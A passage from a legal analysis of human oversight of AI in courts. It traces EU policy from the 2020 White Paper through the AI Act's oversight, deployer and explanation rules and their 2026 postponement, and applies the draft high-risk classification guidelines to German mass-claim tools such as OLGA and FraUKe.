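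The European Parliament passed a resolution on AI ethics in the same month. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* reports that Parliament urged great caution about automated decisions in justice, and wanted states to use such technology only with detailed evidence of its reliability and where meaningful human review is possible. This is looser than the Council's rule, because a meaningful review can still come too late to stop the decision taking effect.

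On 2 December 2020, the European Commission stated in *Digitalisation of justice in the European Union*, a communication on modernising the courts, that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity and decision". Its reason was that only a judge can guarantee genuine respect for fundamental rights, balance conflicting interests and take account of changes in society. Recital 61 of the AI Act later used very similar wording about a "human-driven activity".

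The communication also connects this position to the White Paper. In the public consultation, bar associations, legal practitioners, academics and civil society groups had agreed that some uses of AI in justice pose particular risks to fundamental rights. But when the European Commission summarised the White Paper's own proposals, it listed transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It did not say that the White Paper had already reserved decisions to judges.

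Besides a human decision, the December text calls for judges to "fully understand" the AI applications they use, so that they can explain their judgments. Taken literally, this would rule out any tool built on a large language model, since even the developers of such models cannot fully explain a particular answer. Training could plausibly give judges the "adequate understanding" that the Council of the European Union had asked for, which means knowing how the tools work and what their limits are well enough to avoid both over-reliance and unfounded distrust.

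Writers who cite the White Paper for a Judge-centric rule, under which a judge must make the final decision, are therefore citing the wrong document. Either the Council's conclusions or the December communication would support that rule. The White Paper supports the claim that the Commission wanted human oversight of high-risk AI and, subject to the "could" in its footnote, that courts were a likely high-risk sector. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* makes the same distinction and cites the White Paper only to show that the degree of oversight may vary.

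For a project like A.I.A.Co., whose builders published in 2022, the mistake would change little, because EU policy contained the rule by then. It matters more in an argument about what kind of human control a court needs, because the White Paper leaves room for a system that issues orders by itself and offers review afterwards, and the Council's sentence excludes such a system.

### Whether oversight protects the parties

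A rule that a human must decide does not specify what the human has to do. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, applies this objection to the White Paper. She finds "little substance by itself" in the proposed mechanism, because the Commission did not explain how the system and the overseer must interact for the protection to be meaningful. A judge who clicked "approve" without opening the file would still have validated the €1,400, and the court could prove it from its logs. Koulu thinks oversight appeals to policymakers partly because it is so easy to prove. She fears that it will become "an empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

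Her evidence comes from decades of research showing that people who supervise machines get bored, trust the machine too much, and stop reacting to frequent alerts. Automation can also make people's remaining work harder by taking away the easy parts. The EDPS likewise named blind trust in automated systems as a source of risk that the Commission had overlooked.

Oversight may also put the blame on the wrong person. Koulu borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A judge who approved a wrong figure could easily be blamed in this way, even if the ministry had chosen the software and assigned too many cases for anyone to check. The EDPS also quotes a warning, from a report for the Council of Europe, that decision-makers may fear sanctions for ignoring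 a program's result.

Koulu offers an explanation for the gap in an earlier article, which covers the texts of 2018 and 2019. She argues that EU policy contrasts humans with machines as if their tasks could be neatly separated. She traces the idea to a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in 1951 for air navigation and traffic control. The list assigned judgment and improvisation to humans, and speed and computation to machines. Shared decisions, such as an award that a judge sets by adjusting the software's figure, do not fit this scheme. Koulu finds that the EU texts did not discuss how overseers would do their work, when they should intervene or what expertise they would need.

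The White Paper was written for consultation, so it could leave details to later laws and standards. Alongside human oversight, the European Commission wanted providers to disclose a system's limits and expected accuracy, and to keep records of how they had built and tested it. A judge who knows that a system's proposals are typically wrong by €300 has a good reason to open the file. These points answer the complaint that the proposal was vague, but they do not make people better at supervising the system.

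*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds some detail by setting four conditions for effective oversight: enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The judge in the repair case would need authority to change the €1,400 figure, access to the invoice and to some account of how the software reached that figure, enough concentration to use them, and a wish to decide correctly rather than to clear the backlog. A legislator can therefore define oversight more precisely than the Commission did. But a law can grant power and access much more easily than it can secure concentration and good intentions, which depend on workload and on how a court evaluates its judges.

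The research on supervisors may also fit some court work better than other work. An operator in a control room waits for a rare failure in a process that otherwise runs by itself. In a contested case, the judge has to decide something every time, and both parties have a reason to point out mistakes. If the software overlooks half the invoice, the garage will complain. The judge's work is much more like the operator's when the customer never replies and the judge approves dozens of similar drafts in a row. Automation also saves the most time on these routine claims.

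Hildebrandt would reverse the arrangement and speak of a "machine in the loop". People who understand the AI, and are competent to change the result, would make the decision at the point where it affects someone. Later review, a stop button or design limits would not be enough on their own. Her phrase also fits the order the CCJE mentioned, in which judges consult the software only after reaching their own view. Judges who work in that order lose some of the time the software was meant to save.

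Koulu gives a reason to accept that drawback, drawing on the argument that delays and pauses which look inefficient may give judges the room they need to exercise discretion. In an earlier article, she also suggests that the human in these policies may serve more to make decisions legitimate than to catch errors. On that view, the customer would have a claim to a human judge even if the software were usually more accurate, because a judge can be asked to justify the €1,400 and has to answer for it. A judge who had approved the draft without reading it could not honestly justify the amount or answer for it.

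## From the 2021 proposed AI Regulation to the law in force

In December 2020 the Commission stated that final decisions in court must remain with humans. Less than five months later it published its draft of the AI Act without that statement. The European Parliament restored the statement in 2023 in almost the same words, but only in a non-binding recital. The Act's articles require the makers of court software to let a judge overrule it, and require courts to have competent people oversee it. No article requires a judge to decide the case. Courts will not have to follow most of these rules before 2 December 2027.

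### What the Commission proposed for courts

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), usually cited as COM(2021) 206, replaced the White Paper's two-part test of sector and use with a list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Point 8 of the list covered software meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to a particular case. The program in the garage's claim, which proposes that the customer pay €1,400 of a €2,000 repair bill, would be high-risk under point 8, however small the claim.

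The reasons, given in Recital 40 of the proposal, were that such systems could affect democracy, the rule of law and the right to a fair trial, and that they carried risks of bias, error and opacity. The recital exempted purely administrative work that does not affect individual cases, such as removing names from judgments. It did not specify who must make the decision.

The final law kept this structure but widened the entry to also cover software that someone else uses on a court's behalf, and similar software in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. This partly closes a gap in the White Paper, although a garage and a customer who consult a program without an arbitrator or mediator still seem to be outside the entry. The legislators also removed "allocation of resources" from the recital's examples of harmless administration.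 The European Commission's guidance page *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives systems for drafting judgments as an example of what the entry covers.

### Article 14 in a civil claim

Article 14, on human oversight, changed little between the proposal and the text that Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in 2024. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. These include risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It is easy to foresee that a judge with a long backlog might misuse a drafting tool by approving its drafts unread, so the tool's makers could not assume that judges would read them carefully.

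Under paragraph 3, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the program could hide its figure of €1,400 until the judge has entered their own, or the instructions could tell the judge to read the invoice first. The 2024 text adds that the measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. This supports the argument that a court needs stricter measures than an office, but the article does not prescribe any particular measure.

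Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. In a court, the overseer will normally be the judge.

- They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor how it works. The 2021 proposal required them to "fully understand" these, as the communication of December 2020 had. The final text has the more achievable "properly understand".
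- They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- They must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. In A.I.A.Co., the SHAP breakdown of the percentage would be such a tool.
- They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
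- They must be able to intervene or to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The power to disregard the output is the most important of these for a judge. It rules out software that locks the €1,400 into the order, and a justice ministry could not lawfully buy such a system. But this part of Article 14 only requires that the judge be able to do the things on the list, so the provider has still met it if the judge could have changed the figure but never looked at it. Awareness of automation bias is the hardest to secure by design, because a provider can display a warning but cannot make anyone heed it. The EDPS cautions that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, often because the human lacks real control over the system.

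Applying Article 14 to A.I.A.Co. would leave the judge better informed. Article 13 separately requires instructions that cover a system's accuracy, so the judge would learn that the proposed rent reductions are wrong by 11 percentage points on average. Article 14 would not clearly require the developers to make the judge choose a percentage before seeing the proposed one, though this change would help most.

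Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd from camera footage. It prohibits any action or decision based on a system's result unless at least two competent people have separately verified that result. EU or national law can waive the second person for police, border and asylum authorities if it considers the requirement disproportionate. Article 14(5) therefore does not require two judges to check a draft or a sum proposed by software, such as €1,400.

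The paragraph still matters to the argument about judges because it shows that the legislators knew how to require a human check before anyone acts on a result, which they did for face recognition but not for judgments.

### How the sentence about judges entered the law

Parliament added the statement that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity and decision" to Recital 40. In 2022 the legal affairs committee of the European Parliament (2022) had proposed dozens of changes to the draft but none to that recital. Parliament then rewrote it in Amendment 71 of its position of 14 June 2023. EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, prints the Commission's version and Parliament's side by side, and only Parliament's contains the statement. The committees in charge of the file had reported in May, so the wording may be a few weeks older than the vote. The same phrase had already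 appeared in the Commission's communication of December 2020.

After the 2023 negotiations, Recital 40 became Recital 61, which allows AI tools to support judges' decision-making power or judicial independence but not to replace either. Under the recital, "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The negotiators had dropped the words "and decision" from this sentence. Because it still concerns "final decision-making", the omission gives only limited support to a weaker reading, in which a judge could direct the process while software supplies the decision.

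The word "must" is more unusual, because EU drafters normally use "should" in recitals. Here they chose mandatory wording even though a recital cannot impose an obligation.

### No article reserves the decision to a judge

Suppose a justice ministry let the program send its €1,400 order straight to the garage and the customer to save more time, while an official watched the statistics and could stop the system. It is surprisingly hard to find an article that forbids this.

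Article 5 lists the practices that the AI Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and automated judgments are not among them. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system and override its output, and the ministry would reply that its official can do both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent people, but they need not be judges. The ministry could even argue that the entry in Annex III does not apply, because it covers systems that "assist" a judicial authority and this one would replace the judge. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would mean applying the lightest rules to the riskiest software.

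Opponents of the plan would use Recital 61 to interpret Article 14. They would argue that oversight must be proportionate to the risks and the context, and that the recital shows what oversight the legislators thought courts need. Oversight of a judgment would then be adequate only if a judge decides before the order takes effect. This reading fits the text and gives the recital its normal role. But a court would have to adopt it, and the ministry could answer that a recital cannot add a requirement that the article leaves out.

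A stronger defence of the AI Act is that other law already requires a human judge. Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights both guarantee a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. In a 2020 case about judicial appointments in Iceland, the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit. Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to "the judges". The journal eucrim, which covers European criminal law, accordingly describes the AI Act as reaffirming the judge's role. The EU also has limited power over how its member states organise their courts, which may be why the legislators were content with a recital.

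This reply largely succeeds against a court with no judges, but it is weaker against the ministry's plan if the customer can appeal. Under the European Convention, a body that is not a tribunal may sometimes decide a civil dispute first, as long as a tribunal with full power over the facts and the law can review the decision. Fair trial rights and Recital 61 also give little guidance on how much work a judge must do before signing a draft.

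### What the provider and the court each owe

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a court used A.I.A.Co., the university group would be the provider and the court or the justice ministry would be the deployer. A ministry that commissions its own program and introduces it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

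The provider must make oversight possible, which means meeting Article 14, testing the system, keeping technical documentation and writing the instructions. In October 2020 the member states' governments asked for AI systems for courts to be checked before use. The law requires this check, but the provider carries it out, and no outside body has to approve the system first.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2021 proposal mentioned competence, training and authority only in a recital, and left users free to organise oversight as they saw fit. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee wanted a fuller recital that also covered staff and psychological support. The legislators instead moved the requirement into an article, but did not do the same for the sentence about judges.

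A judge already has the authority but may not have the competence, because a good lawyer may not know what an average error of 11 points implies for the case at hand. "Support" may be the most useful word in the paragraph. The AI Act does not define it, but a judge with three minutes for each file arguably lacks it, and the ministry controls the number of judges. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues that overseers should be treated as part of the deployer's whole decision process. On that approach, a judge's failure to notice that a figure of €1,400 was wrong would raise questions about staffing as well as about the judge.

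Article 26 also gives the deployer smaller duties: to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which may be too short if an appeal takes a year. The deployer must also tell natural persons when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The customer would therefore learn about the program, but the garage has no equivalent right under this article if it is a company.

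### Supervising the software without supervising the judge

The AI Act uses the enforcement system of product safety law. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that removes dangerous toys from shops, can demand documents, inspect systems and order their correction or withdrawal. Applied to a court, these powers could let an official from the executive examine how a judge reached a decision, or withdraw a tool in the middle of a case.

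Article 74(8) requires each member state to appoint a market surveillance authority for court software. This must be either its data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions, including independence. The corresponding rule in the 2021 proposal covered police, migration and asylum systems but not those for courts. Under the same paragraph of the law in force, market surveillance must "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or interfere with their judicial activities. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 74* shows no change to this rule after the amendments of July 2026.

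The GDPR protects courts more than the AI Act does, because it removes the data protection authority's competence when a court processes personal data in its judicial capacity. Under the AI Act, the authority remains competent but must not interfere with judging, so someone has to decide which of a court's activities count as judging.

The authority can examine the provider's training data, error tests and technical documents without interfering in any dispute, and Article 74 gives it full access to them. It can also obtain the source code if other tests have proved insufficient. Logs are much harder to examine without threatening judicial independence. A log showing that a judge approved 60 drafts in an hour and changed none would be excellent evidence that oversight had failed, but it would also come close to revealing how the judge reached those decisions. The rule that protects judges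 from pressure may therefore keep the authority from seeing the best evidence of rubber-stamping. A judicial council or an appeal court could examine such logs with less risk to independence, but the AI Act does not assign them that task.

In *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) attribute the choice of data protection authorities to their longer experience with risks to fundamental rights. They doubt that these authorities will have enough staff and money, since many already struggle to enforce data protection law. Fines may also add little pressure, because each member state decides whether and to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

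In 2026 the legislators added a further protection for national courts. They gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, exclusive power to supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except those used in the administration of justice. If an AI company built a drafting tool for courts on its own language model, a national authority, rather than the EU's executive, would supervise the tool.

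### Assessing the risks and explaining the decision

Article 27, which was not in the 2021 proposal, requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. A court or justice ministry would have to describe how it will use the program, how often and for how long, who may be affected, what harm they could suffer, how human oversight will work, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It would then have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

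For the repair claims, a serious assessment would examine what happens to customers who never reply and whether judges will have time to open the invoice, rather than state only that "a judge reviews every proposal". Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment, and a deployer can reuse an earlier one in similar cases. The ministry could therefore write one assessment for many courts with very different workloads. The 2026 amendments let deployers refer to parts of their data protection assessment instead of repeating them, and the AI Office is to supply a questionnaire. These measures save work but also make it easier to copy answers.

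Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation after a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Judges already have to give reasons, so the right under Article 86 to an explanation of a decision's main elements adds little in a civil case. The right to an explanation of the AI system's role is new. A judgment can explain why €1,400 is a fair price for a repair without mentioning that a program proposed it, and Article 86 would let the customer find out. The customer could then challenge the program's comparison with other repairs on appeal, as well as the judge's stated reasons.

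A judge can argue that the right to an explanation does not apply because the program was only a second opinion and the decision did not rest on its output. Recital 171 strengthens that argument because it describes decisions based "mainly" on the output, a word that Article 86 does not contain. The judges who relied most on the software would owe the fullest explanation, but would also have the strongest reason to play down their reliance.

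It is also unclear whether a company can use the right to an explanation. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee had proposed giving the right to "natural or legal persons" and requiring providers and users to disclose when a system could not produce an explanation. The final article refers to "any affected person" and does not require this disclosure. National law can also restrict the right, as long as it respects EU law, and a government might do so to protect the secrecy of judges' deliberations. If a judge refused to explain, Article 74(8) would obstruct a complaint to the market surveillance authority, so an appeal would probably be the only effective remedy.

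### The postponement to December 2027

The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. It gives late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities as the main reasons.

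| Date | What applies to court software |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The duty to promote staff's knowledge of AI (Article 4), which the 2026 law relaxed |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, formally including Articles 74 and 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk classification, human oversight, deployers' duties and impact assessments (Articles 6, 14, 26 and 27) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

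For now, therefore, a court's main duty under the AI Act towards judges who use such software is to support their knowledge of AI. Since July 2026 the court no longer has to ensure that this knowledge is sufficient, and under the new text nobody has to guarantee any specific level.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on a system being high-risk, and the article that makes court software high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A customer could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and so does not depend on that article. The more natural reading is that the right does not yet cover any system.

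The transitional rule could matter more than the postponement. A system already in use before 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the recitals of the 2026 law, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model came into use. A ministry could therefore install a drafting program in one court in November 2027, extend the same version to every court in the country during 2028, and have until August 2030 to comply. The legislators postponed the starting date by 16 months but kept the 2030 deadline, so software introduced in those 16 months gains a grace period it would not otherwise have had.

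Programs built on language models may lose this benefit sooner. Their makers often replace the underlying model, and a new model could well count as a significant change in design. A simple statistical tool like A.I.A.Co. could stay the same for years.

The standards that caused much of the delay are supposed to turn Article 14 into testable requirements. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on the main duties of the AI Act, including human oversight. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal, a system whose provider follows that standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In July 2026 the European Union still described the standards as delayed and told the Commission to have supporting measures ready by the new date. The Commission must also write guidelines on Article 14 and,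 since the amendment, on deployers' duties under Article 26.

A general standard on oversight has to suit software for recruitment, credit and border control as well as for courts. It can specify how a screen should display uncertainty or how to test whether users notice errors, but is less likely to settle whether a judge should see the €1,400 figure before or after reading the file. The Commission's guidelines or the courts' own rules would have to address that.

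## Which court software is covered: the 2026 draft guidelines and German tools for mass claims

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk court software, and Annex III defines that category for courts in one long sentence. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the first official interpretation with practical examples. Under the draft, software that proposes an outcome or drafts a judgment is high-risk, but most software that only finds or arranges material is not. German tools for mass claims do some of both, and lawyers in Germany already disagreed about how to classify them before the draft appeared.

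The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. They still matter because providers classify their own systems, and the authorities that check them will probably start from the Commission's reading. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance software company. No final version had appeared by early December.

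### How the test works

The test applies only to AI, which the AI Act defines by a system's ability to infer how to produce its output. A program that only follows rules written by people is outside the Act. The presidents of Germany's highest regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026) give the courts' legal aid calculators as an example. A rule-based program could therefore produce the same draft order as a language model without being subject to the oversight rules. The usual justification for this difference is that people can read the program's rules and trace every result.

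To decide whether an AI system is high-risk, the provider must look at its intended purpose, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. In the European Commission's view, human involvement does not change that purpose, so a ministry could not take the program that proposes €1,400 in the garage's claim out of the high-risk category by promising that a judge will review every figure. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. A company that sells a general chatbot also cannot rely on a clause forbidding high-risk uses if its advertising shows judges drafting judgments with it.

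The system must also be meant for a judicial authority or someone acting on its behalf. This covers courts when they decide cases, but not the offices that administer the courts or bodies such as competition authorities. An engineer whom the court appoints to inspect the garage's repair may count as acting on its behalf, but the garage's own engineer and the parties' lawyers do not. A law firm can therefore generate thousands of pleadings with AI without any of these duties, while the court's tool for reading them may be high-risk. The difference is defensible because a pleading binds nobody, but the court presidents report that German judges already have to deal with AI-generated pleadings in mass claims.

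Finally, the system must help with the work of judging. Annex III refers to researching and interpreting the facts and the law "and" applying the law to the facts. The European Commission treats either activity as enough, reasoning that both matter greatly to individual decisions. If a court instead read "and" as requiring both, as a provider could argue, software that misinterprets the evidence would escape the high-risk rules as long as it left the legal conclusion to the judge.

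Retrieving information does not count as help with judging. A search engine that finds judgments containing the words "defective repair" leaves the judge to interpret them. Software that analyses the customer's complaint and suggests suitable precedents begins to interpret the case, so the Commission would probably classify it as high-risk even if it never recommended a result.

### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

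A system that meets the whole test can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3), which exempts software that does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It has to fit at least one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning documents into structured data or sorting them into fixed categories. Ranking documents, or labelling them as more or less useful, goes too far.
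- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by correcting the style of a finished judgment.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, after a person has completed an assessment. It must not replace or influence that assessment unless a person properly reviews the case again.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching. A specific recommendation on the case is no longer preparatory.

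The provider decides whether any of the four exemptions applies, although the European Commission wants providers to read them narrowly. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability, health or economic situation.

Two of the exemptions can cover software used after the judge has drafted a decision, provided it does not propose its own answer. Suppose a judge has drafted a judgment that reduces Marco Rossi's rent by 60%. A tool that noted the draft's failure to consider his tax credit would be exempt, because the Commission accepts a check for unanswered factual questions as an improvement to finished work. A tool that flagged 60% as unusually high might also be exempt, if it explained the discrepancy and left the judge to reconsider the whole case. It would lose the exemption if it also evaluated the judge's personal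 characteristics, since that would be profiling.

A.I.A.Co. would be high-risk even if it hid its percentage until the judge had chosen one. It derives criteria from earlier answers and proposes a new assessment, and the Commission excludes software that does this from the exemption for detecting patterns. The classification is reasonable, because a judge who has carefully settled on 30% can still abandon it on seeing the program's 18%. But it also means that the developers would not get a lower classification by adopting this safer order.

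### How the Commission sorts its examples

The draft contains a list of examples for courts. These are the most relevant to civil cases:

| What the software does | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment, or its reasoning, from the facts and submissions | High-risk |
| Drafts decisions in small claims, or orders for payment | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts, selects precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
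| Extracts facts from similar claims, finds earlier decisions and proposes text for the judgment | High-risk as a whole |
| Transcribes hearings | Not covered |
| Assigns cases by specialisation, workload and holidays | Not covered |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence and locates passages in it | Not covered |
| Sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Searches and summarises published judgments in a public database | Exempt |
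| Checks a finished draft for factual questions it leaves open | Exempt |

Including orders for payment matters because these cases look harmless. The debtor has not disputed the debt, and the program may only fill in a template. The European Commission still rules out every exemption because the draft order is so close to the decision. The guidelines would therefore also cover the software that reformers want to use to automate these orders.

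A small change in function can determine whether a tool is covered. Transcription is not covered, but the answer "could be different" if the software also summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments. A program that assigns cases by workload is not covered, but one that also assesses whether the court has jurisdiction may be. Summarising a published judgment in a public database is exempt, while software that identifies the relevant legal points for a judge and summarises them is likely to be high-risk. The distinction seems to be whether the summary is for everyone or for the case at hand.

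Case assignment shows that these categories depend little on how much the software influences the result. The Commission treats assignment as administration because the software does no legal reasoning. But if judges are as inconsistent as assumed in the argument for A.I.A.Co., software that decides which judge receives Rossi's file could affect his rent more than a summary of the file would.

Under the draft, the outcome of arbitration or another alternative to court need bind only one side for the software to fall within the category, as in consumer schemes whose decisions bind only the trader. If the garage and its customer go to a mediator who can only suggest a settlement, the mediator's software is outside the category. For consumer disputes, 2025 amendments to another EU law require that the parties be told about automated decision-making and allow them to request human review, whether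 or not the software counts as AI.

### OLGA and the diesel appeals in Stuttgart

Mass claims are the strongest practical argument for decision support in German civil courts. After the diesel emissions scandal, car owners sued manufacturers in large numbers. *KI-basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz* (2024), a presentation by IBM, which built the software, puts the backlog at Stuttgart's higher regional court at more than 13,000 open appeals. Four panels of judges heard only diesel cases. Each had received more than 3,000 appeals, far more than a civil panel would normally expect, according to the state justice ministry's answers in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2023).

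The appeals were long but similar. In a speech to the state parliament, the Green parliamentary group (Grüne im Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2024) described claims of more than 100 pages that differed in only a few points, such as engine type and exhaust system. These points were legally important, so a judge had to find them in every file.

The judges had written standard orders that tell the parties the court's provisional view in different categories of case, but matching each appeal with its category by hand took a great deal of time. In 2022 the ministry set up OLGA, short for *OLG-Assistenz* ("higher regional court assistance"). The software analyses the documents, extracts the details that distinguish one appeal from another and puts them where the judge needs them. This spares judges much searching, copying and pasting, and helps them plan hearing days better. Judges from the diesel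 panels helped design the software and still decide the appeals.

The ministry's assessment of OLGA, published by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, is very favourable. Judges reported that OLGA greatly reduced the time needed to establish what the parties disagreed about, and estimated that the existing staff would need many years to clear the backlog without it. However, the assessment gives no measured time saving or error rate. It relies on the impressions of judges, some of whom had helped to develop the tool. Their impressions are good evidence that OLGA made the work less tedious, but weak evidence that it read the files correctly.

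An error would be easy to miss. If OLGA misread the engine type in one appeal, the owner could receive a provisional view written for a different engine. The owner's lawyer should object, but a firm with thousands of clients and automatically generated pleadings may not read each one closely.

### FraUKe and later tools

Air passenger claims are smaller and even more uniform. EU law gives passengers fixed compensation for many long delays and cancellations, unless the airline can rely on extraordinary circumstances such as a severe storm. The German judges' association put the number of such cases at 125,000 in 2023, up 80% in a year, according to a document from the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia (Landtag NRW). About 37,300 of them went to the local court in Cologne, where Lufthansa is based.

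Frankfurt tested a program called FraUKe (*Frankfurter Urteils-Konfigurator Elektronisch*) for these claims. It analyses pleadings, extracts data about the case and suggests blocks of text for the judgment. For example, if a passenger's flight arrived five hours late, it might extract the flight number and the length of the delay and suggest a standard paragraph about storms. The judge would have to decide whether a storm caused the delay and whether the airline could have avoided the delay.

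Other tools are less tied to one kind of claim. Codefy, tested at the regional court in Hechingen, organises case files to help judges navigate them. Judges there noticed they spent less time studying files, and two of them gave its functions the top two school grades in a questionnaire, though two judges are too few to support much of a conclusion. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg records €9 million in federal money, up to 2026, for StruKI, a tool that would organise and summarise court files in general. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia are developing a language model for the courts. The ministry in Stuttgart also expected to reuse lessons from OLGA, and perhaps OLGA's underlying model, in future mass claims.

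In April 2026 the court presidents still named OLGA, FraUKe and a similar program called MAKI as examples of AI for mass or very large cases. They said many of the states' AI projects were in advanced development, testing or pilot use. But they called the justice ministries' applications isolated solutions that sometimes duplicated one another, and they want common national standards and shared development.

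They also think that structured data or simple rules often suit courts better than machine learning. Air passenger claims are an example. dpa-AFX's *Neues Onlineportal für Klagen von Fluggästen* (2025) reports that the federal justice ministry has opened a portal where passengers can check their claim by answering standard questions and then create a lawsuit. Seven courts near large airports accept these lawsuits electronically. If the portal passed on the flight number and the delay as separate pieces of data, the court would not need AI to find them in a pleading.

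### Applying the test to the German tools

One of the European Commission's examples closely resembles these programs. It is a system for repetitive cases that extracts facts, groups similar claims, searches for earlier decisions, and suggests text for the judgment based on how similar cases ended. The complete system is high-risk, but one that only extracted facts and grouped claims could be exempt because those tasks are preparatory.

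FraUKe would therefore probably be high-risk. Extracting the names of the parties and their lawyers for a summons is a narrow procedural task, and extracting a flight number looks similar. Suggesting paragraphs for the judgment is not a narrow procedural task, because the paragraph about storms may determine whether the passenger receives any compensation. The provider could not exempt the extraction function by classifying it separately, because its results determine which paragraphs the program suggests. The Commission assesses linked modules as one system to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting their products.

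OLGA is harder to classify. If it only extracts details and groups appeals, it matches the part of the example that can be exempt. But the judges in Stuttgart had a standard order ready for each category, so placing an appeal in a category could in effect select the text that the owner receives. If the software itself matches the category to an order, the whole system looks high-risk. If a judge reads the extracted details and chooses the order, the provider has a reasonable case for an exemption. The provider could also argue that judges wrote OLGA's orders, whereas the system in the Commission's example bases its suggestions on earlier outcomes.

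Whether Codefy is high-risk depends on how it organises the file. Sorting documents into fixed folders would be procedural, but ranking them by importance would not. StruKI would be more likely to count as high-risk because of its planned summaries, especially if they select the parties' main arguments for the judge. The language model from Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia could be high-risk or not, depending on the purpose its provider gives it.

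These classifications will have little immediate effect, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 and tools that courts already use may have longer to comply.

### When is a fact undisputed?

The court presidents completed their paper less than four weeks before the draft guidelines appeared. They reported a legal dispute in Germany about systems that extract facts from the parties' pleadings, mark them as disputed or undisputed, and insert them into a judgment or use them to group cases. One side regards this as preparation, because the judge has not yet decided anything. The other points out that Annex III expressly includes help with researching and interpreting facts, so preparation for the judge cannot always be exempt.

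The presidents preferred to assess the specific risk of each system. They noted that the software makes a preliminary selection, which exposes the judge to automation bias. Their approach is more useful than relying on a general label such as "preparatory", but it gives a provider less certainty before a product goes on sale.

The Commission's example settles part of the dispute, since extraction and grouping alone can be exempt. It does not mention marking facts as undisputed, which deserves stricter treatment. German civil courts generally treat an uncontested fact as admitted and need no evidence for it. Suppose an airline writes that the passenger "cannot show" a five-hour delay. Software that reads this as a statement about evidence might mark the delay as undisputed, and a judge who trusted the label would award compensation without examining the point. The software would have removed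 the issue on which the outcome depended, even though it proposed no outcome.

Marking a fact as undisputed requires interpreting what each party meant. Under the Commission's explanation, a system that assigns meaning or resolves an ambiguity goes beyond retrieval. A provider would therefore have a weak case for exempting this function, even though it comes early in the judge's work.

### Influence before the final decision

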